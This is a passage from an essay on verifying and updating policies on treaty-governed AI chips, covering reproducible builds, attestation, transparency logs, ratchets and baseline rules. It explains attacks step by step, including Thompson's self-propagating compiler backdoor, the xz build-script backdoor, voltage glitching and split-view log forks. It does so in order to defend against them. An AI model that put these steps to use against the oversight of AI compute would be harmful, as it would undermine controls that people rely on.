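- **The same release archive.** The result would contain the backdoor and match the distributed file, so every party would have signed it.
- **The repository.** The result would not contain the backdoor, since nothing would unpack the disguised files. It would differ from the distributed file, and someone might have asked why.
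- **A repository that also contained the script.** Both builds would contain the backdoor and match. Only a reader could have caught it.

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building xz from both the archive and the repository and investigating any difference. This would work only if the build triggered the malicious script. According to Freund, the script acted only on certain Linux systems with certain tools, and only during a build of a Debian or RPM package (the two most common formats). A party that compiled both copies under other conditions would probably have got two matching files, neither containing the backdoor. To find the backdoor, it would have had to compare them with the file that users received.

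For a chip policy, the parties could hash the repository itself in step 1 and generate everything else from it. They could also delete all test files before compiling, so that nothing hidden in them could reach the chip.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

Even if all the parties start from the right source and their hashes match, they may have used the same dishonest compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It relies on the fact that programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version:

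1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises one target program, such as the login program, and inserts a backdoor when compiling it.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler recognises its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result, and deletes both changes from the source.

The compiler's source is now clean, but the installed compiler reinserts the attack whenever it compiles that source. If the target were the guarantee processor's firmware, every party using this compiler would get the same backdoored file and would trust it more because their hashes matched.

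David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for this attack, in the 2000s. To check that a compiler *C* is the result of compiling its own source *s* with itself, the parties need a second, unrelated compiler, *T*.

1. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *C*₁.
2. Compile *s* with *C*₁ to get *C*₂.
3. Check whether *C*₂ and *C* are identical.

*C*₁ will differ from *C* because different compilers choose different machine instructions. But if *C* does only what *s* specifies, both follow the same procedure and produce the same output when they compile the same input, so *C*₂ is identical to *C*. If *C* contains Thompson's attack and *T* doesn't, *C*₂ is clean and differs from *C*. Wheeler showed that the test was practical by applying it to the widely used compiler GCC, with Intel's compiler as *T*.

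The test assumes that *T* compiles *s* correctly and contains no attack aimed at *s*. *T* can be slow, or even contain attacks on other programs. The test also requires reproducible compiler builds and a trustworthy computer to run on. Someone still has to read *s*, because the test would miss an attack written openly in the source. This method suits rival states because each can choose a *T* that it trusts. An attack on *C* would go undetected only if every state's *T* contained it too.

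The parties can also build the compiler up from a program small enough to check by hand. Malka describes how a tiny program can build a simple assembler, which translates basic instructions into machine code. That assembler builds a better one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Developers of Guix, another version of Linux, have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes. The parties must still review the source of every stage, and the first program needs a processor and usually an operating system to run on. Huberdeau's compiler pnut, described in the Reproducible Builds report for February, starts from readable source and any standard command shell. The parties could repeat the process with several independent shells and compare the results.

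Reviewers have to check the early stages of the build chain thoroughly. NixOS compiles xz near the start of its chain, before it has the tools to build xz from the repository, so it had to use the maintainer's release archive. The malicious version reached NixOS users through that archive.

Verified compilers address a different problem, mistakes in the compiler's design. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, comes with a computer-checked proof that the compiled program can only behave in ways the source allows. The proof does not cover programs with errors whose effects the rules of C leave undefined. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs, but none in the verified part of CompCert.

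But the proof covers only CompCert's algorithm, and another compiler has to turn CompCert into a program people can run. Thompson's attack could happen at that step. CakeML, a verified compiler for a different language, closes this gap. Its developers compiled it inside a proof assistant, so their proof covers the compiler's own machine code. The parties could also prove properties of the policy's machine code directly, as Anthropic's Claude did for open-source libraries. They would then need to trust their model of the processor, but not a compiler.

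### Sending policies as data

The parties could avoid compiling each update by giving the chip an interpreter, a fixed program that reads a policy and applies it. The approvers would sign the policy's text. When policy 2 replaced policy 1, a counterparty could compare the few lines it had read with those the chip received, and an owner could do the same without knowing anything about compilers.

The interpreter is still compiled code, so the parties need to rebuild it and check the compiler. But they would do this once, whereas a compiled policy would need a new build for every update. As with the measuring code, changing the interpreter should require more signatures than changing a policy.

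The interpreter stays in the trusted computing base, and a flaw in it affects every policy. The Rust version of Cedar, for instance, has more than 15,000 lines, and its parser once accepted malformed policies. An interpreter could also contain a deliberate backdoor, like Thompson's compiler. It might apply every policy correctly until it received one with a particular combination of numbers, and then ignore the limit on *F*. The sender could trigger the backdoor years later with a policy that looked harmless to everyone who read it.

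The format should allow only plain letters, digits and symbols, because some characters are invisible or change the order in which a screen displays the text around them. The policy also has to be human-readable. Some interpreters run bytecode, a compact set of instructions that a compiler produces from source, and using one of those would bring back the compilation step.

An interpreter also restricts updates to what its language can express, so a policy that needs a new kind of measurement would have to wait for a new interpreter.

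### Attestation

After all this, a counterparty knows which file ought to be on its rival's chips. Attestation is a way to ask a chip what it is running:

1. When the chip starts, a small program built into the hardware computes the hash of the firmware before running it. It stores the hash where the firmware cannot change it.
2. The counterparty sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number and the hash with its private key.
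4. The counterparty checks the signature with the chip's public key and compares the hash with the one from its own rebuild.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old report. If everything works, the report proves that the device holding that key loaded that firmware when it last started. If policies are data, the report must also include the hash of the current policy, or it would identify only the interpreter. An attacker who exploits a bug can sometimes change a program in memory while it runs, and a hash computed at startup would not reveal the change.

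A chip's firmware report can be trusted only if the chip's private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracts the key could make a chip appear to be in another place. That person could also sign a report with any firmware hash. The counterparty also needs a correct list of public keys, since a dishonest manufacturer could add keys that belong to no real chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list so that outsiders can compare them.

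These checks also depend on trustworthy hardware. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which the owner briefly disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks a signature, which can make it accept unapproved firmware. Attestation would expose that firmware only if the chip still computed the hash correctly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. They also list checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published design as an open problem.

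No party can check a chip by recompiling it, but Petrie and Aarne propose some substitutes. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips. Alternatively, a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions, and follow the majority when they disagree. A manufacturer would then need a second one's help to cheat.

### Reviewers who have only the binary

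The sender may refuse to provide source code, leaving a counterparty or owner with only the compiled file, or binary. A decompiler can turn machine code back into something like source, but compilers usually discard names and comments, so the result is hard to read.

AI has made it much easier to reconstruct source code from a compiled program. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to do this for commercial games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. The task suits AI agents because they can check their work automatically against the original game. In the strictest check, the agent compiles the new source with the compiler that the game's developers used and compares every byte of the result with the original.

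If the compiled source exactly matched the file on the chip, a firmware reviewer would have readable source for that file without relying on the sender's claims about it. The reviewer could then look for suspicious clauses, or translate the rules into formulas and compare them with the old policy. The match would be just as convincing if a rival's AI had written the source, because anyone could repeat the compilation.

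But the compiler used for the comparison must be trustworthy. If the sender's compiler inserts a backdoor, the AI could write source code without one, and the same compiler would reinsert it and produce a perfect match. The reviewer should therefore apply Wheeler's test to the compiler first, or analyse the machine code directly.

If the reviewer cannot obtain the compiler, an exact match is unlikely. The reviewer can still test whether the rebuilt program behaves like the original, but these tests could miss a clause like the one in P₃ that blocks a single job by its hash. The AI might leave that clause out of the new source, and every test would still pass.

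Even an exact match does not recover what the programmers meant. The AI has to invent the variable names, and a variable it calls `operationCount` may hold something else. Firmware is harder to interpret than a game because it often communicates with hardware through numbered addresses. The rebuilt source might show that the policy blocks a job when the value at a certain address gets too high, but only the chip's documentation or experiments on a real chip could show whether that value counts operations or measures temperature. Unexplained hashes and the weights of a classifier would be as hard to interpret as in the original source.

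Game developers also rarely expected anyone to review their code for a treaty, whereas a sender with something to hide could deliberately scramble its firmware or encrypt it so that only the chips could read it. If it were encrypted, the reviewer would have nothing to decompile, and refusing the update would be sensible.

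## Public policy registries

A counterparty that has rebuilt policy 2 from source knows what that file contains, but not whether every chip will receive it. Suppose the approvers publish policy 2 and then sign a second version for one data centre in region B. If the second version cuts the site's limit from 10²⁵ operations to 10²³, the owner will notice and can show everyone the signed file, but the owner has no reason to complain if it raises the limit to 10²⁸. The chips accept the second version because its signatures are valid, and attestation reveals it only to someone who can query those chips.

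A public registry can close this gap if chips refuse any policy that isn't in it. A web page listing the policies would not be enough, because whoever runs the page could delete an old entry or show visitors from one country a different list, and nobody could prove it afterwards.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record whose completeness outsiders can check cryptographically. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates four checks that people tend to confuse:

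1. The log contains a particular entry.
2. The log has only grown, so nobody has removed or changed anything.
3. Everyone sees the same entries.
4. The entries themselves are acceptable.

Standard software can do the first three, but someone has to read the entries to do the fourth.

### The hash tree

A log arranges its entries in a hash tree. Take a log with eight policies, where `h1` is the hash of the first policy and `H` hashes two values joined together:

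```
h12   = H(h1, h2)      h34   = H(h3, h4)
h56   = H(h5, h6)      h78   = H(h7, h8)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)    h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

The operator signs a checkpoint, a statement of the root and the number of entries. Changing one bit of any policy would change the root.

To prove that the sixth policy is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: `h5`, `h78` and `h1234`. The recipient hashes the policy to get `h6`, combines it with `h5` to get `h56`, combines that with `h78` to get `h5678`, and combines `h1234` with the result. If this gives the signed root, the policy is in the log. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million policies needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Even with a new policy every ten minutes, a log would take 19 years to reach a million.

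A similar proof shows that nobody has removed or altered earlier policies. When the log had only four policies, its root was `h1234`. A reader who kept that root now asks for `h5678`, hashes the two together, and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had removed or altered one of the first four policies, the result would not match. Other log sizes can take a few more hashes, but the proof stays about as short.

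### Split views and witnesses

Both proofs apply to a single tree, but a dishonest operator can keep two trees. One might contain the published policies, while the other also contains the version with the 10²⁸ limit. In an attack called a split view, the operator gives the favoured data centre valid proofs from the second tree and everyone else valid proofs from the first.

The operator can't merge the trees later, because their roots will never match again. The internet standards body IETF is drafting a design for logs of encryption keys. Its *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) describes such a fork as permanent and easily detectable. But somebody still has to compare checkpoints from both sides to detect it. An overview by the Austrian organisation A-SIT lists several ways to arrange this, including having readers exchange checkpoints and using a blockchain.

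Witnesses can also guard against forks in the log. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only after confirming that it extends the last one the witness signed. An honest witness therefore won't sign checkpoints from both branches of a fork. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a user of the log can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before trusting a proof.

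If each chip requires signatures from at least *M* of *N* witnesses, chips can accept two conflicting checkpoints only if at least 2*M* − *N* dishonest witnesses sign both. With 15 witnesses, the operator might need only one dishonest witness if the minimum is 8 signatures, but would need at least seven if it is 11.

Requiring many witness signatures also makes it easier to block updates. Suppose three rival blocs run five witnesses each and chips require 11 signatures. No bloc can create a split view without help from another, but any bloc can stop all new policies by switching off its five witnesses. This changes little if every bloc can already veto policies as an approver, but if policies are approved by majority vote, it would give each bloc a veto that the treaty did not intend.

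The chips and the log's auditors must also rely on overlapping sets of witnesses. If the two sets were completely separate, the operator could show each set a different tree without any witness noticing.

### Logs in use

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency. Browsers tell real websites from impostors using certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded by creating public logs, which now hold billions of certificates. Chrome has required logging for one class of certificate since 2015 and for most public certificates since 2018, according to Encryption Consulting. Chrome's rules became stricter in June 2026, and DigiCert (2026), a large authority, announced that it would log even its test certificates.

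The logs themselves sometimes fail. In July 2025, Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, reported that one of the internet company Cloudflare's new logs was missing data, and withdrew Cloudflare's request for Chrome to accept that family of logs. A member of the Chrome team credited the discovery to an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer. In January 2026, Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, announced that another log was offline, and Ayer pointed out that Chrome still listed it as usable. A similar mistake could stop a governed chip from accepting any new policy. If the only log on the chip's list had closed, it could not accept even a policy that corrected the list.

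Sigstore, launched in 2021, logs signatures on open-source software. That March, a reader warned on the Linux news site LWN (2021) that Sigstore's log software did not yet protect against split views. A network of witnesses later began monitoring Sigstore, along with Google's log of Android system software and a firmware log for Linux computers. Transparency.dev describes a newer network of 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, which receive their own firmware through a log. Custodians around the world hold the devices, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the network. Rival states would want to run their own witnesses.

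Apple's system is closest to what a governed chip would need. Some of an iPhone's AI requests go to Apple's servers. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts these requests only for servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log, so a server running a secret version would receive no data. Apple also hides which user a request comes from, so that an attacker who has compromised a few servers can't steer a chosen person's requests to them.

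In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple will still control the software and publish every compiled version, but that the full set of protections will be phased in over the summer. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* adds that Apple keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware it uses. Treaty parties would want a similar record of governed chips.

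### How a chip would use a log

For a chip policy, the process could work like this:

1. The approvers sign the policy and submit it to the log with its source code and build instructions.
2. The log operator adds the entry and publishes a new checkpoint.
3. Each witness confirms that the checkpoint extends the previous one, then signs it and adds the time.
4. The approvers bundle the policy, their signatures, the proof of inclusion and the witnessed checkpoint into one file.
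5. The chip checks the approvers' signatures, recomputes the root from the policy and counts the valid witness signatures.
6. The chip confirms that the new checkpoint extends the last one it stored, and only then installs the policy.

Eleven signatures of a common type take up 704 bytes, and with the proof of inclusion they add less than 1.5 kilobytes of data. Petrie and Aarne want signatures that can withstand quantum computers. These signatures are larger, and eleven would take up about 27 kilobytes with one standard scheme.

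The chip should require a proof of inclusion, which shows that the policy is already in the log. Certificate logs have traditionally issued a signed promise to add a certificate later, and Apple allows them up to 24 hours to do so. With updates every ten minutes, a chip could go through 144 policies in that time. According to Valsorda, newer kinds of log let users check proofs of inclusion instead. Apple also requires certificate logs to be available 99% of the time, which permits more than three and a half days of downtime a year, so chips would need a choice of several logs, and auditors would have to read all of them.

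A log could also expose the secret extensions described earlier, which let a few approvers keep an old policy running. If chips accept only logged extensions, everyone can see that the old policy is still in use. A chip could also require its policy to be the last entry in a recent checkpoint, which it can check because the proof shows the entry's position and the checkpoint gives the total number of entries. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to future research.

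### Chips without an internet connection

The chip checks a file, so it does not have to contact the log. The file can arrive on a drive or through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne propose diodes for delivering frequent licences to isolated data centres, and Davidad imagines the authorities broadcasting new policies through them.

An isolated chip can't compare its checkpoint with those of other chips, so it depends on the witnesses to rule out a split view. The owner can help by keeping a copy of each incoming file and using a computer outside the sealed network to compare the file's checkpoint with the public log. Whoever controls the deliveries can still hold back newer policies, but only until the current one expires.

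### Waiting periods

A log guarantees that a policy is public, but it might be published only one second before it takes effect. To give people time to read it, chips could refuse any policy until it has been in the log for a minimum time. The witnesses' timestamps would show the policy's age, and the chip would run the newest policy that had been in the log long enough.

In the earlier example, the approvers signed the successor to a 90-day policy on day 85. With a 14-day waiting period, chips would not accept the successor until day 99, nine days after the old policy had expired. To avoid that gap, the approvers would have to publish the successor by day 76 or extend the old policy. Extensions should not need a waiting period, because everyone has already had time to read the policy.

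Waiting periods conflict with Davidad's plan for emergencies. If policies changed every ten minutes and each had to wait a week, chips would always be running week-old rules. The treaty could let emergency policies skip the wait if they had extra signatures and expired after, say, two days. Chips would still require proof that the policy was in the log. But an approver group could declare an emergency to halt a rival's training run, then sign another emergency policy when the first expired, so the treaty would also have to limit how often emergency policies could be used.

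Publishing a security fix can reveal the loophole it closes to every owner, and a 14-day wait gives them time to use it. Apple can log a program's hash immediately and publish the program itself up to 90 days later. That delay would not work well for chip policies, because a policy with a three-month lifetime could expire before anybody outside the approver group had read it.

### Confidential test material

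To keep a policy's test data confidential, the approvers could log only a hash of the test file combined with a long random number. Without the random number, a developer who suspected what the test contained could hash guesses until one matched.

Chips would then refuse any other test file, so the approvers could not secretly give one company a harder test. Once the test was retired, they could publish the file and the random number, and anyone could confirm that they matched the logged hash. The prospect of later publication might discourage an unfair test. But if the file contained a question designed to make one company's models fail, that company would already have lost months of work.

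During the waiting period, an owner could run its model against the new test and learn whether it passes without seeing the test itself. Petrie and colleagues describe evaluations in which the device hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, and reveals only the result. They note that a prototype already exists on current hardware. The approvers would have to limit the number of attempts, since a developer could otherwise keep adjusting a model until it passed.

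### Licences issued or withheld for one owner

Both example policies allow any licensed job. A log of policies would show everyone this rule but not who receives a licence. An authority could follow the published policy and still shut down one company by refusing to renew its licence.

A licence is proof that the authority issued it, as Petrie and colleagues point out, but a refusal leaves no such evidence. They also argue that withholding a licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because an owner could block any shutdown message. The authority can therefore use its strongest power without signing anything.

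One remedy is to log the applications too. If the treaty gave the authority 30 days to reply, anyone could see which applications had gone unanswered. Suppose the authority replied on time to 98% of applications from region A and 40% of those from region B. The counterparty could demand an explanation, though the gap would not prove discrimination. Aarne and Petrie suggest a different safeguard, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. A chip would then stop working only if all of those states refused, but the most lenient of them could license anybody.

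A public list of licences would also reveal commercial and military secrets, such as how many chips a company has and when it plans a large training run. The IETF is designing logs of encryption keys that let people look up the keys attached to an account without downloading the whole log. A licence log could protect secrets in a similar way, by letting owners look up only their own entries. The witnesses would still ensure that each owner saw the same log as the auditors.

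### Proving that nobody signed something

Sometimes a state would want to prove that it has not issued a licence. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports that some of its chips have been lost, when it may have moved them to a secret data centre. Other states can't inspect the missing chips, but they would be reassured to know that the chips had no valid licence.

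Petrie and Aarne say that proving an approver never signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the approver's private key. Even then, the other parties would have to trust that the approver had no other copy of the key.

A log makes this proof unnecessary if the chips' firmware rejects licences that aren't in the log. The parties then only need to check that the log contains no licence for the missing chips. For example, if 5,000 chips disappear the day after receiving three-month licences and no renewal appears in the log, the chips should all stop working within three months. This assumes that their clocks and tamper protection still work.

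Proving that a log lacks an entry is harder than proving that it contains one. A log operator can't prove that a search has returned every matching entry, so Transparency.dev advises anyone checking the contents to download the entire log. Downloading it would not help if the entries were hidden to protect the owners. The parties could instead use a verifiable map, a hash tree with a fixed place for each chip's serial number. The operator could then prove that a chip's place was empty without revealing anything about the other chips.

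### Who reads the entries

Witnesses do not examine what an entry contains. Transparency.dev describes who can judge the entries in four existing logs:

| Log | What an entry records | Who can tell that an entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | a website's certificate | the owner of the web address |
| Go checksum database | the hash of one version of a software package | anyone, by looking for two hashes for the same version |
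| Sigstore | a signature and the signer's identity | the person or organisation named as the signer |
| USB Armory firmware | the source version, build tools and compiled file's hash | anyone, by rebuilding the file |

Anyone could rebuild a chip policy from its source code and confirm that the result matches the logged file. But only the chip owner knows which jobs it plans to run next month, and each counterparty has to judge for itself whether the policy is fair. If a small cloud company doesn't read the log entries, probably nobody else will check them on its behalf.

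Even experts can fail to read a log they depend on. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to find websites. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them.

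Cloudflare runs certificate logs and sells a service that monitors them for customers, but it missed unauthorized certificates for its own address, 1.1.1.1. Its report *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons. Cloudflare's alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, its filters let through too many harmless alerts for staff to review, and it had therefore left alerts off for some of its own addresses. Staff also misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. The certificates were discovered partly by luck, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged.

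A chip that rejects unlogged policies would remove that element of luck, but owners would still get too many alerts. At one policy every ten minutes, a log would gain 52,560 entries a year. Cloudflare has since stopped alerting customers about certificates it issued for them. An owner could similarly have a solver compare each new policy with the last, and have a person review it only if the verdict on a planned job changed.

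Some entries would remain obscure even to careful readers. If the approvers logged P₃, the policy that blocks a single job by its hash, every state and company would see the number *c* and have proof that everyone else had received the same one. But they could not tell from the log which training run the policy was meant to stop.

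## Limits fixed in advance on what an update may do

The parties could avoid puzzles like the unexplained number in P₃ by agreeing beforehand on what updates may contain and building chips that reject anything else. They would study these limits closely once, and then have less to read whenever a new policy arrived.

### Numbers within an agreed range

The simplest limit lets an update change only certain numbers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a smaller majority could approve such changes. Consider a template that allows a job if at least one of these conditions holds:

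- the job has a licence;
- *R* is A and *F* ≤ *a*;
- *R* is B and *F* ≤ *b*.

Suppose the treaty lets *a* and *b* each take any value from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. An update then consists of only two numbers, so it cannot add a clause like the one in P₃. Raising either number can only allow more jobs, so the strictest update sets both to 10²⁵. An owner whose jobs all stay below 10²⁵ therefore never needs to read an update.

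A counterparty needs to check the ranges more carefully. Setting *a* to 10²⁶ and *b* to 10²⁵ gives policy 2, so by accepting the ranges, a counterparty with most of its chips in region B would let a smaller majority impose policy 2 at any time. To prevent this, it could insist on a further rule that *a* and *b* must always be equal.

Numbers that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose the approvers may choose any delay from one day to six months before a new job can use unexplained data. If each job is limited to 10²⁶ operations, a developer needs ten jobs to reach 10²⁷, and the three-month delay discussed earlier makes the nine waits between them add up to more than two years. With a one-day delay, the waits would add only nine days.

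In an emergency, agreed ranges would let the approvers cut both limits to 10²⁵ within minutes and skip the waiting period, because everyone would already have had time to prepare for that setting.

The constitution of Cardano, a public blockchain, sets limits like these, called "guardrails", on changes to the network's settings. A script tests each proposed change against the guardrails that a program can check. For the rest, a committee votes on whether the change is constitutional. Intersect's *Technical Rationale for Guardrails* explains that software cannot detect every harmful condition, so some guardrails can only be guidance.

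If the programmed version of a Cardano guardrail differs from the written one, the programmed version prevails until a vote changes it. Treaty parties that copied this clause would have to check the code at least as carefully as the text. Cardano's voters can also amend most guardrails with 65% of the active voting stake. A coalition of that size could remove a limit and then do what the limit had forbidden, so a limit that the majority can repeal alone doesn't protect the minority.

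### Ratchets

Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet under which rules can only become more permissive. Any job the chip already allowed would stay allowed, so an owner would read a new policy only to find out what else it permitted. A counterparty would still have to read everything, because each update could let its rival do more.

A chip could enforce the ratchet by requiring a proof with each update, as in proof-carrying code. The proof would have to show that the new policy allows every job the current one allows. The chip would install the new policy only if its proof checker accepted the proof, and would otherwise keep the current one.

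Policy 2 would fail this test, because it blocks unlicensed jobs in region B that policy 1 allows.

Even if region B's limit were raised back to 10²⁶, the ratchet would reject policy 2 because the policy also removes the exemption for small clusters. That exemption makes almost no difference in practice, so removing it is a harmless simplification. The parties could have the chip compare only jobs that can finish within a year, but the check would then have to include an assumption about chip speed.

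A ratchet also makes mistakes permanent. If the approvers accidentally sign a limit of 10⁶² instead of 10²⁶, every later policy has to allow jobs up to that size.

Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet is often unreasonable, since governments may want to start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence of danger grows. They can imagine using one after a major AI incident that convinces everyone the risks are real but leaves their extent unclear. The first policy would ban all jobs above a moderate size, and later ones would add exceptions for types of job found to be safe. Even then, better training methods could eventually make jobs below that size dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent the approvers from lowering the limit.

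Software for controlling AI agents uses ratchets in the opposite direction, so an agent's permissions cannot grow without approval. *Progent* (2025) describes a system whose policies list the tools that an agent may use. When an update arrives, a solver checks whether it permits anything new. If it does, the update needs approval. Otherwise, the system applies it automatically.

A treaty could likewise require fewer signatures for an update that only tightens the rules. But such an update can still place nearly all of its burden on one party, as policy 2 does. A counterparty in region B would therefore need a separate protection against unequal treatment before it could safely accept fewer signatures.

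### What a ratchet demands of the format

A chip can enforce a ratchet only if it can reliably compare the old and new policies, which gets harder as the policy format becomes more expressive. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act in the physical world, uses a very small format. A policy consists of conditions that must all hold and conditions that must not, each using one of seven operators. These test, for example, whether two values are equal, whether a value is on a list, or whether a timestamp is recent enough. The system can automatically admit an update that only tightens the policy, for instance by shortening a list of permitted values. Any other change needs the owner's approval.

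None of the seven operators compares quantities, so this format could not express *F* ≤ 10²⁶. A comparison operator would be easy to add, since a lower limit is always stricter. But if a policy contains a trained classifier, comparing its old and new weights won't normally show whether the new classifier allows everything the old one did. The parties would have to leave the classifier unchanged or exempt it from the ratchet.

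The code that measures jobs raises a similar problem. Suppose the old counter misses 5% of operations and an update corrects it. Some jobs that used to pass would now exceed the limit, although the text of the policy has not changed. A ratchet that compared only the text would miss this change, but one that also covered the measuring code would block a legitimate correction.

A ratchet would protect an owner from a bad update, but not from an authority that withholds a licence or from approvers who let a policy expire without signing a replacement.

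### Baseline rulesets

A baseline ruleset is a small set of permissions that no update can take away. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that every chip could always return to a permanently approved version of its firmware that restricts only cluster size. This would stop the approvers from using compulsory updates to impose increasingly intrusive rules.

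Suppose the baseline allows any job on a cluster of up to 256 chips, provided the cluster's outside connection is too slow for it to work as part of a larger cluster. The owner in our example runs many small clusters. If they meet this bandwidth condition, the owner can read the baseline once and ignore policy 2 and every later policy. Clusters that exchange a lot of data with each other may not qualify.

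The counterparty has to consider what its rival could do with the same permission. A chip's speed doesn't increase after sale, but training methods improve. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 256 chips perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a year. If the computation needed to train a given model halved every year, then after five years the same cluster could train in one year a model that takes about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. The approvers could not withdraw the permission from chips already in use.

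Petrie and Aarne note that the baseline is hard to set because a generous one leaves little for the treaty to govern and a very strict one is almost the same as having none. They suggest a version that slows the chip down instead. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also favors throttling, arguing that a complete shutdown is often too drastic because it stops unrelated work on the same system.

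A baseline could also permit specific large jobs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign some jobs as permanently safe to run, such as a particular model with particular safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Most chips that only run finished models might then never need an operating licence. But people may discover how to misuse a model long after its release, when it is too late to withdraw the approval.

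Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would make majority voting easier to accept, since a state that lost a vote could fall back on it. They doubt a baseline would satisfy a major state, which would still be unable to do frontier AI research.

### Rules about future rules

A baseline sets a floor under what every policy must allow. The parties could also set a ceiling on what any policy may allow. For every job *x*, a new policy *P* would have to satisfy two conditions:

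- if Floor(*x*) = allow, then *P*(*x*) = allow;
- if *P*(*x*) = allow, then Ceiling(*x*) = allow.

The owner would mainly study the floor, and the counterparty would mainly study the ceiling. As with the ratchet, whoever writes an update would supply a proof, and each chip would check it.

Suppose the floor allows every job of up to 10²⁵ operations, and the ceiling blocks unlicensed jobs on more than 256 chips once they pass 10²⁶ operations. The chip would reject P₃, because that policy's author could not supply the proof. It would accept P₁ and P₂, so an owner planning an unlicensed job of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in region B, or a counterparty worried about unequal treatment, would still have to read each new policy.

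The parties could add the earlier test for equal treatment of regions as a third condition, which policy 2 would fail. But Aarne and Petrie point out that it is hard to state precisely that future rules must not favour particular states.

### Bounded delegation in hardware

Limits like these need a check that an ordinary update cannot rewrite. Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Reconfiguring System-Level Protection Through Bounded Delegation in RISC-V MCUs*, built one for microcontrollers, the small processors inside cars and other devices. On these chips, hardware rules specify which programs may use each range of memory addresses. Existing chips can restrict which programs may edit a rule, but generally not what changes those programs make. A program allowed to edit its own rule could therefore give itself access to another program's memory.

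Cunha and colleagues give every rule an owner. When a program asks to change a rule, the hardware does the following:

1. It rejects the change if the program does not own the rule.
2. If the change would activate the rule, or extend or move its address range, the hardware compares the new range with the other active rules.
3. It rejects the new range if it overlaps a rule with a different owner, unless the program already owns an active rule that contains the whole of the new range.
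4. If the change passes, the new rule replaces the old one in a single step. Otherwise the old rule stays in force.

For example, the firmware might keep a rule for addresses 0–999 and give a program the rule for 200–299. The program can shrink its range to 200–249 without going through the firmware. It can't extend the range to 200–349, because that would overlap the firmware's rule and the program owns no rule that covers the whole range.

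The check needs little extra hardware or time. With eight rules, it added 7.1% to the memory checker's logic and 1.2% to its storage elements. With 64 rules, the figures were 10.9% and 3.0%. Changing an address range takes nine clock cycles plus up to one for each active rule. With eight rules, that is at most 17 cycles, or about a tenth of a microsecond on the test hardware. Ordinary memory accesses took two cycles with or without the check.

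Delegation also saved time. In a test based on a software update, a program that owned its rules changed two permissions in an average of 876 cycles, compared with 16,304 when it had to go through the firmware. A treaty might save time in a similar way by letting a smaller group adjust numbers without reconvening every approver.

Checking that *a* and *b* stay within their ranges would take the same kind of comparison as checking an address range, so hardware like this could probably do it. Checking whole policies is much harder. Cunha and colleagues' hardware doesn't examine changes to permissions, so a rule's owner can grant any program access to the rule's own range. A similar check on a governed chip might confirm that an update affected only region B but accept any new limit there, including zero.

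Any program can also claim memory that no active rule covers. If treaty parties used the same approach and forgot to cover some type of job, those jobs would have no limit. The design does not try to resist physical attacks or denial of service. The owner of a governed chip might attack it physically, and one of the main reasons to have limits is to protect the owner from a hostile authority that wants to stop their jobs.

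### The case against early use

Davidad's original concept depended on restricting future policies. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, the device would enforce an agreed policy by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The restrictions would stop governments from adding a reporting requirement afterwards. In his talk, Davidad says he also wants the approvers to be able to give up certain powers irreversibly, so that their promises are credible.

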